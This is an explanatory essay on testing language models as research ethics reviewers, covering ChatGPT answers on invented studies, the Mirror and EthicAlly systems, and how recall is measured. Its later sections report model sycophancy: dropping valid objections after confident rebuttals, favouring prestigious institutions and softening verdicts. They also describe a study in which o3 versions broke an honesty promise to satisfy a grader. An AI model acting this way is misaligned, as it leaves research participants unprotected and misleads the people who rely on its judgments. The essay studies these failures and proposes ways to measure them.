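In *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) asked ChatGPT 11 questions, most of them about invented studies described in a few lines. The paper appeared in February 2025, but the researchers used the January 30, 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. They repeated the questions to check that the answers were consistent, and two research ethics experts then discussed the answers. Nobody scored the answers or compared them with a committee's review. The researchers printed every answer they received, so readers can check the results.

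Four of the questions described a study and asked for the ethical considerations. Every answer had eight headings, seven of which were always the same: informed consent, confidentiality, risk minimization, beneficence, justice, deception and data management. The table shows each answer's eighth heading and one important concern the answer left out.

| Study | Eighth heading | Missing concern |
|---|---|---|
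| Blood and memory tests in 50 people with dementia | Use of placebo | Who decides for people who cannot consent |
| Brain scans and a test lasting one to two hours in 500 people with depression | Mental health protection | What to do if someone reports suicidal thoughts |
| Lumbar puncture in 100 people with dementia | Vulnerability of dementia patients | Bleeding that can damage nerves |
| A skin cancer drug for people with pancreatic cancer | Vulnerability of patients | Which standard treatment patients would go without |

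The blood test study gave no treatment, so it did not need a placebo. The answers for depression, dementia and pancreatic cancer all contained the same sentence about screening participants and providing support during and after the study. All four answers also warned against recruiting only from vulnerable populations who may be less able to consent. That advice makes little sense without an explanation for the dementia study, which needs participants with dementia.

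Mori and colleagues acknowledge the repetition and call some of the answers superficial, but they credit other answers with more than they contain. They interpret the answer on depression as linking the burden of the long test to the participants' condition, although it never mentions the test's length or the strain of completing it. They also credit the model with understanding Japan's own research guidelines, but the printed answer does not mention Japan and describes the guidelines as a collection of international documents. They asked ChatGPT whether it could make ethical judgments about research, and it answered that it could not. Neither this answer nor its claim to have learned the guidelines is good evidence of what it can do, since a model's description of its own abilities is not a test of them.

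After asking about consent for the lumbar puncture study, Mori and colleagues asked, "What are the possible risks?" The model listed headache, infection, allergic reactions and bleeding that could lead to paralysis or death. When they had asked earlier about the study's ethical considerations, the only risks it mentioned were headache and infection. The new question did not hint at bleeding, so the model evidently had this information and had not used it. The new answer still needed checking, because it put the frequency of headache at up to 40 percent, which is far too high for the blunt-tipped needles that many clinics now use.

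They also asked, "Is it necessary to consider dementia when giving explanations?" The model answered that it was, recommended plain language and repetition, and explained that a relative or guardian could consent for someone who could not. This was its most useful answer on dementia, but the main point was already in the question. The leading question also drew out more detail on consent by "authorized representatives", which the model had mentioned briefly in its previous answer.

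A current model would very probably give fuller and more specific answers than a chatbot from January 2023. The study's design would still limit what those answers could show, because a few lines of text contain little for a reviewer to find.

### What a short case leaves out

A shortened version of the dementia trial would read something like this: "In a study of 200 people with early dementia, participants will take a new tablet or a placebo for 18 months and have two lumbar punctures. What are the ethical considerations?" It omits the liver findings, the withdrawal of current medicine, the recruitment by patients' own doctors and the single signature, so no reviewer could find those problems in it.

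Short cases also make it impossible to tell whether a safeguard is missing. If a summary doesn't mention liver tests, the full protocol may still include them, so a general reminder to monitor side effects is a reasonable response. The same reminder would be a poor response to a full protocol that omitted the tests, which would be a serious gap. Human experts might also produce generic lists from only three lines. Mori and colleagues did not test this, and they recommend a comparison with a human committee as a next step.

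Researchers have begun to test models on protocols in animal research. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 test at the University of Pittsburgh that used models from OpenAI and Google to screen protocols for common errors before human review. Average precision was 80 percent or higher, but Hosseini and colleagues do not report recall. The models struggled to interpret and compare information in tables, including the classification of pain and distress. Protocols for studies on people often put the schedule of procedures in a table too, and a model that misread the dementia trial's schedule could base its assessment on the wrong number of lumbar punctures.

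Researchers could also use complete protocols to test whether a model weighs risk at all. They could prepare several versions of the dementia trial that differ only in the earlier liver findings, with damage in 0, 1, 5 or 20 of the 80 people, and give each version to the model in a fresh session. Experts may disagree about how much liver damage is acceptable, but they should agree that the trial becomes harder to justify as the number rises. A model that recommended "close monitoring" every time would have recognized the liver damage without weighing it. The researchers could then keep the liver findings the same, change the expected benefit or allow participants to stay on their current medicine, and check whether the model's verdict changed in the right direction.

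## Reviewing a whole application

A reviewer with a complete application has to work out which of many rules apply to the study, then find the evidence for each in a long set of documents. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempts both. Most of the team work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and one belongs to the ethics committee of a Fudan hospital.

Mirror has two modes. For minimal-risk studies, it checks the application against one rule at a time, much as an expedited reviewer might. For riskier or more ambiguous studies, it simulates a committee meeting. Both modes use EthicsLLM, a language model the team fine-tuned for ethics review. The team scored the rule checker on 100 real applications, but the only evidence for the simulated committee is experts' comments on ten invented ones.

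### Training a small model on ethics texts

EthicsLLM is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Ding and colleagues compared it with, has 671 billion. A model as small as EthicsLLM can run on a hospital's own computers, so confidential applications don't have to leave the institution.

The team collected about 1.6 billion tokens of text on ethics and regulation and used it to produce 41,218 training questions with answers.

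| Source | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 7,174 | 21,743 |
| Papers | 14,630 | 13,587 |
| Regulations and guidelines | 538 | 4,286 |
| Expert consensus statements | 82 | 1,602 |

Another language model, Doubao-1.6-seed, wrote several questions about each paragraph. Software then grouped questions with similar embeddings and kept one from each group. Doubao also removed questions that were ambiguous or needed outside context. About a tenth of the final questions came from regulations and guidelines, and more than half came from books.

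Each question also needed a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning that leads to the answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the base model, reasoned through a sample of questions without seeing the answers, and human annotators kept the sound examples. Doubao then used those examples, along with every question and its answer, to write reasoning for the whole set. It was instructed to hide that it had been given the answer, and an automatic filter rejected any reasoning that revealed this. Most of the training reasoning was therefore written to justify a known answer, whereas a reviewer has to reach a conclusion from the documents without being given one.

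Fine-tuning adjusted the model's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

N is the number of training examples, and the sum covers every token of every training answer. P is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the training answers, whether or not they are ethically sound, so the quality of Doubao's work matters a great deal.

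Ding and colleagues first tested EthicsLLM on 8,498 questions, some on research ethics in general and some on interpreting regulations. Answering directly, it got 76.1 percent right on general questions and 66.1 percent on regulatory ones. The base model scored 65.4 and 54.0 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 73.2 and 62.2 percent. When EthicsLLM reasoned before answering, its scores fell to 69.3 and 62.9 percent. Ding and colleagues suspect the reasoning in the training set conflicted with the base model's own style. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored highest, at 83.2 and 82.1 percent.

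The general questions favor EthicsLLM because they came from the same collection as its training questions. Doubao also helped grade the open-ended answers, and EthicsLLM had learned from text that Doubao wrote.

### From regulations to a checklist

Mirror stores each rule in four parts: a condition, a subject, a duty word and an action. The Common Rule's requirement on injuries, which the dementia trial's consent form breaks, would look like this:

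| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | The research involves more than minimal risk |
| Subject | The researcher |
| Duty word | Must |
| Action | Explain any compensation and treatment available after an injury |

To build the rules, software splits regulations into clauses and extracts each duty. It then groups duties with similar embeddings, merges each group into one rule and divides that rule into the four parts. Merging is risky because a duty and its exception can have similar embeddings. Ding and colleagues found the conditions the most error-prone part, so they had experts review and correct them. For example, without the words "more than minimal risk", the injury rule would flag every harmless survey.

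The finished rules form a graph that links people and institutions to the actions required of them. It has separate sections for different settings, such as biomedical experiments, social research and studies of existing data. When an application arrives, Mirror works through it as follows:

1. It identifies the setting from details such as the study type and the participants, and selects the matching section of the graph.
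2. It identifies the parties involved, such as researchers, participants and institutions, and collects every rule attached to them.
3. For each rule, it retrieves the 20 passages of the application whose embeddings are closest to the rule's. A second model reads each passage alongside the rule and picks the five most informative.
4. EthicsLLM reads the rule and the five passages, then gives a verdict of compliance or violation, with reasons and references.
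5. The system compiles a report with a summary of the main risks and an appendix that covers every rule.

Many retrieval systems keep only the few rules that look most relevant. Mirror checks every rule left after the second step, because Ding and colleagues consider a missed duty worse than an unnecessary check. That precaution can't help if the first two steps go wrong. A study assigned to the wrong setting would never be checked against the right rules. Mirror might also miss the rules on legal representatives, which the researchers overlooked, because the dementia application doesn't mention anyone who could consent on a participant's behalf.

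Retrieving five passages works better for confirming that a statement exists than for showing that it is absent. EthicsLLM can report a missing injury statement only by inferring from five passages that no other page contains one. It could detect the second lumbar puncture only if the five passages included the relevant lines of both the protocol and the consent form.

### One hundred real applications

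For the main test, experts marked the rule violations in 100 real, de-identified applications and gave supporting passages and reasons. Three general models reviewed the applications without Mirror's rules, then with its rules, retrieved passages and structured prompts. Experts also rated the reports for professionalism, which covered clarity, completeness and similarity to an expert's report.

| Model | Mirror's rules and retrieval | Recall | Precision | F1 | Professionalism |
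|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| EthicsLLM (full system) | Yes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The scores allow an estimate of the underlying counts. A total of 144 expert-marked violations is the smallest that gives whole-number counts in every row except the two for Qwen3-8B. On this estimate, GPT-4.1 found 22 violations and raised 78 false alarms without the rules, and found 91 violations and raised 43 false alarms with them. The full system found 136, missed 8 and raised 42 false alarms. The 95% interval for its recall would be about 89 to 97 percent, or somewhat wider if the system tends to miss violations in the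 same application together.

Fewer than one false alarm for every two applications would add little work for an ethics office. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that proponents of language models in ethics review want them to flag errors and omissions so that people can concentrate on harder questions. The full system would suit that role if its scores held up elsewhere.

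GPT-4.1's recall of 15 percent is weak evidence about its ability to recognize ethical problems, because the model had to find violations of particular rules without a copy of those rules. A human reviewer from another country might also do badly on that test. An ethics office could put its own rules in the prompt, so it would have no reason to use a model this way.

### Where the improvement came from

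In the second half of the test, the general models had the same access to the rules as EthicsLLM, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Qwen3-8B is the most informative comparison because EthicsLLM is the same model after fine-tuning. Mirror's rules and retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's recall from 12 to 55 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 94 percent, so each accounts for about half of the gain.

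EthicsLLM's recall on the applications was 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's, a surprisingly large gain from fine-tuning given that it led by only 3 or 4 points on the ethics questions. Reporting violations more readily cannot fully explain the gain, because EthicsLLM's precision was higher too. Fine-tuning may have made the model much better at applying a rule to a passage. It may also have taught the model an interpretation of the regulations that the expert labelers happened to share, which would help less at an institution with a different interpretation.

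More information about the labels would help to separate these explanations. Ding and colleagues do not say how many experts labeled the applications, how often those experts agreed or whether they had also refined the rules. If the same people labeled the applications and refined the rules, their view of when a rule applies would be built into both the system and its reference standard. The general models received the same rules, so this overlap would raise their scores as well. Testing EthicsLLM without the rules would also have shown how much of the regulation it had learned in training.

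The labels list only broken rules, so the recall of 94 percent covers only rule violations. A model might get no credit for objecting to an application that complied with every rule but exposed people to an unreasonable risk for trivial knowledge.

The professionalism ratings deserve little weight. Access to the rules quadrupled GPT-4.1's recall but left its professionalism rating at about 0.4, and DeepSeek-V3's rating was 0.20 with or without them. The experts seem to have rewarded tone and format much more than accuracy. Ding and colleagues do not mention hiding from the experts which system wrote each report.

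The applications were fairly easy. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that most were relatively standard life-science studies and that too few were high-risk clinical trials, multicenter studies or sensitive social research. The test therefore doesn't support using the system to review the dementia trial.

The general models compared with EthicsLLM were also limited. They date from late 2024 and early 2025, and none reasoned before answering, because the team ran this test without chains of thought to keep it transparent and reproducible. That ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which had done best on the ethics questions. A newer reasoning model given the same rules could well match EthicsLLM, and a committee would then need Mirror's rule base but not its specially trained model. Ding and colleagues intend to release their data, model and evaluation tools, which would make this easy to test.

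### A committee of language models

In committee mode, Mirror runs several agents, which are language models instructed to play particular roles. Chinese regulations specify the kinds of expertise a committee must have, and Mirror has one agent for each: ethics, life sciences, medicine, law, the study's own field and the public. Another agent acts as ethics secretary, organizing the review but not voting, and another plays the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study.

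Each expert agent first reviews the application alone, considering ten topics: consent, risk, data protection, vulnerable participants, the study's scientific merit, fairness, compensation, conflicts of interest, accountability and coordination between jurisdictions.

The experts then raise their concerns with the investigator agent, which can explain the plan or propose a safeguard. If an expert finds the reply adequate, the concern counts as provisionally resolved. After a fixed number of rounds, the secretary collects the unresolved concerns, records any disagreement between experts and recommends changes.

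For the dementia trial, the medical agent might ask what happens when participants can no longer understand the study. The investigator agent would find no plan in the documents, and the secretary would ask the real researchers for one. This exchange could distinguish a known defect from missing information. However, the investigator agent might also invent a plan that the researchers never made, or persuade the medical agent to drop a valid concern.

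Senior ethics experts wrote ten synthetic applications for this mode, with dilemmas that no rule settles. Experts, possibly the same ones, compared the output with that of general models and commented freely, without giving scores. Ding and colleagues describe two of the applications.

One application was for a study of a hereditary disease within families, with family trees and optional genetic tests. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 raised concerns about consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Mirror's expert in genetic medicine pointed out that the tests could reveal that a child was not genetically related to a supposed parent, which the application did not mention. The investigator agent had no clear plan for disclosing such a result or supporting the family, so the concern remained unresolved.

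The other was a trial of a traditional herbal formula for a chronic condition. Its ingredients were legally classed in China as both food and medicine. Both general models found no major ethical concerns and cited the complete documentation, ordinary recruitment and suitable safety monitoring. Mirror's expert in traditional medicine asked whether anyone had assessed the toxicity of each ingredient for the patients in the trial. The investigator agent could not supply this evidence, and Mirror requested more information on the formula's pharmacology.

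Both concerns are sensible, and the one about parentage is impressive because the reviewer has to imagine what the study might discover. But misattributed parentage is a well-known problem in genetic research, so it may have appeared in EthicsLLM's training data. The herbal case is harder to assess. A mixture legally classified as food may still be unsafe for people with a particular illness, but committees could reasonably differ over how much evidence a widely used formula needs.

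Two cases chosen by the system's developers cannot show how often it finds such problems or how many poor objections it raises. The comparison may also have been unequal. Ding and colleagues say in their description of the method that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each acted as a single reviewer, but in the results they name DeepSeek-V3 instead of R1 and say that all the models had identical committee configurations. If the general models did work alone, Mirror had many more chances to notice something, since its six experts, each covering ten topics, make 60 assessments before the discussion starts. A fairer test would give GPT-4.1 the same roles and number of attempts, then have experts judge every concern without knowing which system raised it.

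### EthicAlly and social science

A system of fixed rules is less suited to social research, where methods often change during a study. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research institution in Austria. Austrian law requires ethics review of biomedical research but not of social research, so access to training and committees varies widely, sometimes between departments of the same university. Funders and journals increasingly ask for ethics approval anyway.

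EthicAlly is much simpler than Mirror. A researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal on a web page. The software adds a structured prompt and sends everything to Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic, which returns a report within about a minute. The prompt lists essential principles, such as informed consent, confidentiality and social justice, that apply to every proposal, and contextual principles that apply only where relevant. The contextual principles include cultural sensitivity, approaches suited to people who have experienced trauma, and whether participants would rather be named than anonymous. The report gives an ethical risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests improvements.

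The research context matters when deciding whether to name participants or keep them anonymous. Under a checklist from clinical research, naming a participant would count as a failure of confidentiality, but an artist or activist may want credit for what they say in an interview.

Grohmann does not propose automating committees and objects to some plans to do so. A model trained on a committee's past decisions would also learn the committee's prejudices, such as a bias against qualitative methods. Mirror largely avoids this danger because it is trained on published texts, but it therefore has less information about how committees handle difficult cases. EthicAlly is for researchers who are still designing a study or preparing an application, and it doesn't accept clinical research.

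A committee that later reads the application can catch what EthicAlly missed, but some of EthicAlly's intended users have no committee. The web page tells users always to seek advice from a committee or its equivalent, and Grohmann's own committee accepts applications from outside researchers who have no other. If users without a committee don't seek that advice, EthicAlly's report could be the only ethical check on their studies.

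### How tests can produce both 15 and 100 percent

In a preprint on animal research, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reportedly found every issue in 50 proposals. The newer GPT-4.1 found 15 percent of the violations in Mirror's test when it worked without the rules. Both results could be correct, because "finding the issues" can refer to very different tasks.

The clearest evidence comes from Mirror, where GPT-4.1's recall on the same 100 applications rose from 15 to 63 percent once the system supplied the rules and the relevant passages. Many tests provide this kind of help from the start. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used 32 queries, each of which specified what to look for in a participant information sheet. The models in the University of Pittsburgh's test on animal protocols screened for common errors. A perfect score on the 50 proposals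 would be less surprising if they involved a similar task.

How detailed the reference list is can make just as much difference. The committee made six requests to the dementia researchers, including one to add a statement on injuries. Suppose a model reports that the consent form should explain what happens after an injury, that the researchers should minimize risk, and that people with dementia need extra protection. If the scorers sort the six requests into three topics (consent, risk and vulnerable participants), the model has found all three, and its recall is 100 percent. If they instead require the model to raise the specific problem behind each request, it has found only one of the six, the injury statement, and its recall is 17 percent.

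Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave far better feedback than GPT-3.5 on deliberately poor research protocols. The task required some inference, because the protocols did not state every bad practice clearly. But a protocol full of faults offers many chances to say something useful, and the researchers recommend further tests on better protocols. By contrast, Mirror's applications seem to have contained fewer than two marked violations each and to have complied with many other rules. The GPT study also found that the models gave better feedback after earlier prompts mentioned data ethics, so the preceding conversation can change a score.

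Omissions are another source of difficulty. *Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, a preprint on published life-science papers, reports that language models made more errors when a paper did not mention a practice than when it did. Models would therefore tend to score higher on a test whose flaws are mostly stated in the protocol, such as an excessive dose, than on one whose flaws are mostly omissions.

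If experts compile the reference list by reading only the model's report and confirming each point, the list will contain only issues the model found, which guarantees a perfect result. Their checks measure precision, but someone summarizing the study in a hurry could write that the model found every issue. To discover what the model missed, the experts have to search the documents themselves, preferably before they see any output.

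Even a genuine recall of 100% means little without a precision figure, and the sample size also limits how precisely recall can be estimated. If each of the 50 animal proposals contained one issue and the models found all 50, the 95% interval for recall would still extend down to about 93%.

Success on one part of a review does not show that a model can do the others. *Generative AI in animals in science* (Robinson, 2026), written by the chair of the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the UK government on animal research, lists possible uses of generative AI, from checking an application against a list of criteria to making an initial analysis of harms and benefits. The committee does not yet endorse any of these uses and recommends reserving judgment. A perfect score on a list of common errors would support using a model for the checklist, but the model could earn that score without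 deciding whether the expected knowledge justifies the animals' suffering.

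## Sycophancy and leniency toward applicants

A model can find a serious problem in an application and still approve the application. Suppose it objects that a dementia trial has no plan for participants who lose the ability to decide for themselves, and the researchers reply that their team is highly experienced and the patients are in safe hands. The objection should stand because the reply contains no plan. Dropping it would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the judgment its user seems to want, or the preceding text suggests, against the evidence.

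Dropping an objection after a good reply is a normal part of review, and most of the English committees that considered the trial on feeding preterm infants did so. A model that never changed its assessment would be useless at this stage, so a test has to distinguish replies that solve a problem from replies that only deny it.

### Why a model might favor the applicant

The usual explanation for sycophancy is how models are trained. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's preferences between answers. According to *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, assuming the user is right makes a model seem more helpful, so this training can reward agreement.

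Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, covering disputed facts, the user's opinions and personal advice. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example responses to instructions, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Human approval may still matter indirectly, if developers chose the example responses because people liked them, but skipping preference training would probably not produce an impartial reviewer.

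The application itself also favors the researchers. They write it to win approval and choose which earlier findings to describe, while participants usually have no say in it. A model that reads only the application therefore gets only the researchers' account.

The user may also be the applicant, as with EthicAlly, which researchers use to check their own proposals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on forum posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. On average, models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of the cases where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Applicants likewise describe their own studies when they seek approval. But ethics committees check protocols against written rules, so the rate could be much lower in ethics review.

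A model may also learn to please whatever scores it during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The copies then worked on a task that they could finish by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

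Siding with the grader in that study is different from siding with an applicant, and it can mean acting against the user. If developers trained a model to review protocols and its grader rewarded long lists of objections, the same tendency could make the model too harsh. Released models also go through safety training, so the study's percentages do not measure how often those models would behave this way.

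### Four kinds of leniency

Favoring the applicant can take several forms, and a model might show one without the others.

| Effect | What it would look like in the dementia trial |
|---|---|
| Accepting the protocol's account of its risks | The protocol calls the tablet "well tolerated", and the model repeats this despite signs of liver damage in 5 of 80 people |
| Deferring to prestige | The model accepts a thin safety plan from a famous hospital but questions the same plan from an unknown clinic |
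| Giving way when the applicant objects | The model drops its concern about capacity after the researchers say that patients are in safe hands |
| Softening the verdict | The model lists the missing capacity plan and the false claim of benefit, then recommends approval with minor edits |

A model can soften its verdict without lowering its recall, because it still lists every issue. If researchers score only the first review, recall also stays the same when the model later drops an objection.

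Nobody appears to have published a direct test of these effects in research ethics review. Hey and colleagues sensibly told their models not to assume that the "Sephora Kids" proposal was ethical or unethical overall, but they used the same wording in every run and did not challenge the models' reports. Mori and colleagues repeated their questions to ChatGPT without changing the framing. In Mirror's simulated committee, an investigator agent answers the experts' concerns, but Ding and colleagues do not report how many valid concerns the experts dropped. The general models' mild verdict on Mirror's herbal trial could be due to leniency, or they may have missed the problem.

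### Prestige, tone and rebuttals in peer review

The closest evidence comes from the review of scientific papers. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. The sample had 25 papers from each of the conference's four outcomes, which ranged from rejection to an oral presentation. They varied one thing at a time and measured how much the average score changed.

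| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper attributed to a leading laboratory | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Paper attributed to a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Key claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Key claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident rebuttal without new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

The penalty for an obscure institution was much larger than the bonus for a famous one. If the same pattern held in ethics review, small hospitals would receive extra objections more often than famous ones would avoid them. However, the researchers put the attribution in the model's instructions, where it may have more influence than a letterhead in a long application. Status also does not always sway models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' stated opinions influenced models' answers, but their claimed level of expertise made almost no difference.

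An institution can also matter for good reasons, such as better facilities for monitoring participants. A test of how prestige affects the judge therefore has to change the institution's name and keep the facilities the same.

The penalty for cautious wording is worrying because an honest account of risk is often cautious. A researcher who writes that lasting liver damage "cannot be ruled out" might score lower than one who calls the tablet "well tolerated". But GPT 5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording, so it did not simply reward confidence. Ethics review could penalize candor in a simpler way, because a reviewer can more easily object to a risk the researchers admit than to one they leave out.

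Wang and colleagues found that rebuttals without evidence raised the average score by 0.53 points and lowered no scores. They give two different figures for the share of papers whose scores rose, 81 percent and 89 percent. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones. The researchers do not report second scores requested without a rebuttal, so part of the rise might have come from asking again. They also do not compare these rebuttals with ones that contained evidence, which would show whether the models could tell the two apart.

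Human reviewers change their scores too. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7 percent of reviews. But people seem to be more selective than language models. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), clarifications backed by evidence were most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect.

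### Generous scores

Models can give generous scores even when nobody argues with them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared scores for papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and a Llama model and a Qwen model each gave 7.9. The 2.5-point gap between GPT-5 and the human reviewers was larger than the 1.53-point gap between accepted and rejected papers in the human scores.

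Leniency varies a lot between models, though. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined 300 submissions to the same conference. Gemini was generally more favorable than the human reviewers, even toward some rejected papers. OpenAI's model and Claude gave ratings close to the human ones for rejected papers and posters, but lower than the human ones for papers chosen for talks. Models and people often raised similar kinds of concerns, so Gemini's higher ratings may have reflected a softer verdict on the same faults. The evidence for this is weak, because two reviewers can both criticize a paper's experiments and mean quite different faults.

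The reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026 show a smaller difference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) classed 21 percent of them as almost fully AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in model-written reviews and 4.13 in human-written ones. The gap may be small because people who submitted a model's review could still choose the score.

A high average score may reflect how a model uses the scale rather than sycophancy. A committee could correct for that with a stricter threshold, as long as better applications still scored higher. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) suggests that they may not. Reviews written entirely by models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and their scores for soundness, contribution and presentation barely rose as quality improved, so a stricter threshold would do little to separate good papers from bad ones.

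Applicants who draft their protocols with AI may have a further advantage. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5 gave papers written by language models an average score of 5.77 and matched papers by people 5.44. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the model-written paper, human judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3 percent. GPT-5.5 and human judges probably disagree less on typical papers, since these pairs were extreme cases.

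None of these scores translate directly to ethics review. A protocol can be excellent science and still treat participants badly. Most applications also end in requests for changes, so a lenient model would do most of its damage by leaving out requests or wording them too weakly.

### Pushback on moral and factual questions

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how eleven recent models responded to pressure on moral questions. The models judged 240 short first-person stories, each about an action that might be wrong or acceptable. The researchers then replayed each answer, followed by a line from the user and a request to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the user's line so that they could subtract changes that happen without pressure.

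When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the rate of changed verdicts rose by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, but did not change for Claude Opus 5. When the user instead mildly disputed the answer without stating an opinion, the rate rose by only 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose more under this mild challenge (21.7 points) than under the opposing opinion (13.1 points). A single caving score could therefore rank models in the wrong order for a particular committee, depending on whether its applicants mostly dispute objections or mostly assert that their plan is fine.

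Pressure had the most effect on close cases. When a model's repeated answers to a story had been split, the effect was about 40 points larger than when they had all been the same. This matters for ethics review because the hardest questions, such as whether the placebo arm of the dementia trial is acceptable, are likely to be close cases. But the stories had no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict was not necessarily worse.

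Questions with known answers avoid that problem. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists that it is wrong. Proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4 percent of the time on problems they had solved themselves, ranging from 1.6 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best current models can therefore resist this pressure very well when they can recalculate the answer. A model can similarly check whether the dementia protocol includes two lumbar punctures, but it cannot calculate whether a risk is reasonable.

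Smaller models may be much worse at resisting pushback. Yang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under increasingly forceful rebuttals, the finished versions switched from correct to incorrect answers on mathematical and medical questions at rates of 43 to 68 percent. These tests differ too much from the engineering problems for a direct comparison. Still, a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should not rely on results from larger models.

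### An experiment on ethics review

Researchers could start with 50 protocols that each contain one serious flaw, chosen so that a panel of experts agrees it must be fixed before approval. Each would have a sound counterpart with only that flaw repaired. They would then vary three things while keeping the study itself the same:

- **Framing:** A plain description, or one that stresses the benefits and the team's care for patients.
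- **Institution:** A famous university hospital, or an unknown clinic with the same staff and equipment.
- **User role:** A committee member, or the applicant asking about "our protocol".

Each version of a protocol would go to the model in a fresh session. If the model flagged the missing capacity plan in 45 protocols when they named unknown clinics, but in only 35 of the same protocols when they named famous hospitals, the change of name would account for the ten missed flags, apart from random variation between runs. The researchers could detect softened verdicts by showing people the model's list of issues without its recommendation, asking what decision the list supports, and comparing their answers with the model's recommendation.

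For every flawed protocol that the model flags, the experiment would continue with three separate copies of the conversation. One adds a neutral request for a final judgment. Another adds a confident assertion, such as "Our team has managed these patients safely for years." The last adds a real safeguard of similar length and tone, such as a capacity check every three months and a relative who can withdraw the participant. The caving rate is then:

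caving rate = valid flags dropped after an empty assertion / valid flags raised in the first review

Suppose Model E flags 40 of the 50 flawed protocols and drops 12 of those flags after an empty assertion. Its caving rate is 12/40, or 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 18 to 45 percent. If it also drops 3 of the 40 after the neutral request, the assertion itself accounts for about 9 of the 12. The neutral request is an essential control because models can change their answers even without pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11 percent of cases, compared with 15 to 34 percent under explicit false pressure.

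A low caving rate can also come from excessive severity, as an invented Model F shows.

| Result | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed protocols flagged | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Flags dropped after an empty assertion | 12 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| Flags dropped after a real safeguard | 34 of 40 | 2 of 50 |
| Sound protocols flagged | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Model F never gives in to pressure from applicants, but it objects to nearly everything and rarely accepts a correction to the protocol. Researchers should also challenge a model's mistaken flags on sound protocols by pointing to the passage it overlooked, and count how many flags it withdraws. *AfriSyCo* (2026) describes an existing benchmark, SycoBench-600, that also distinguishes resisting misleading pressure from accepting a genuine correction.

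Evaluators also need to report recall next to the caving rate. A model that flagged only the 20 most obvious flaws and dropped 2 of them would have a caving rate of 10 percent, but it would end with only 18 flaws flagged, compared with 28 for Model E.

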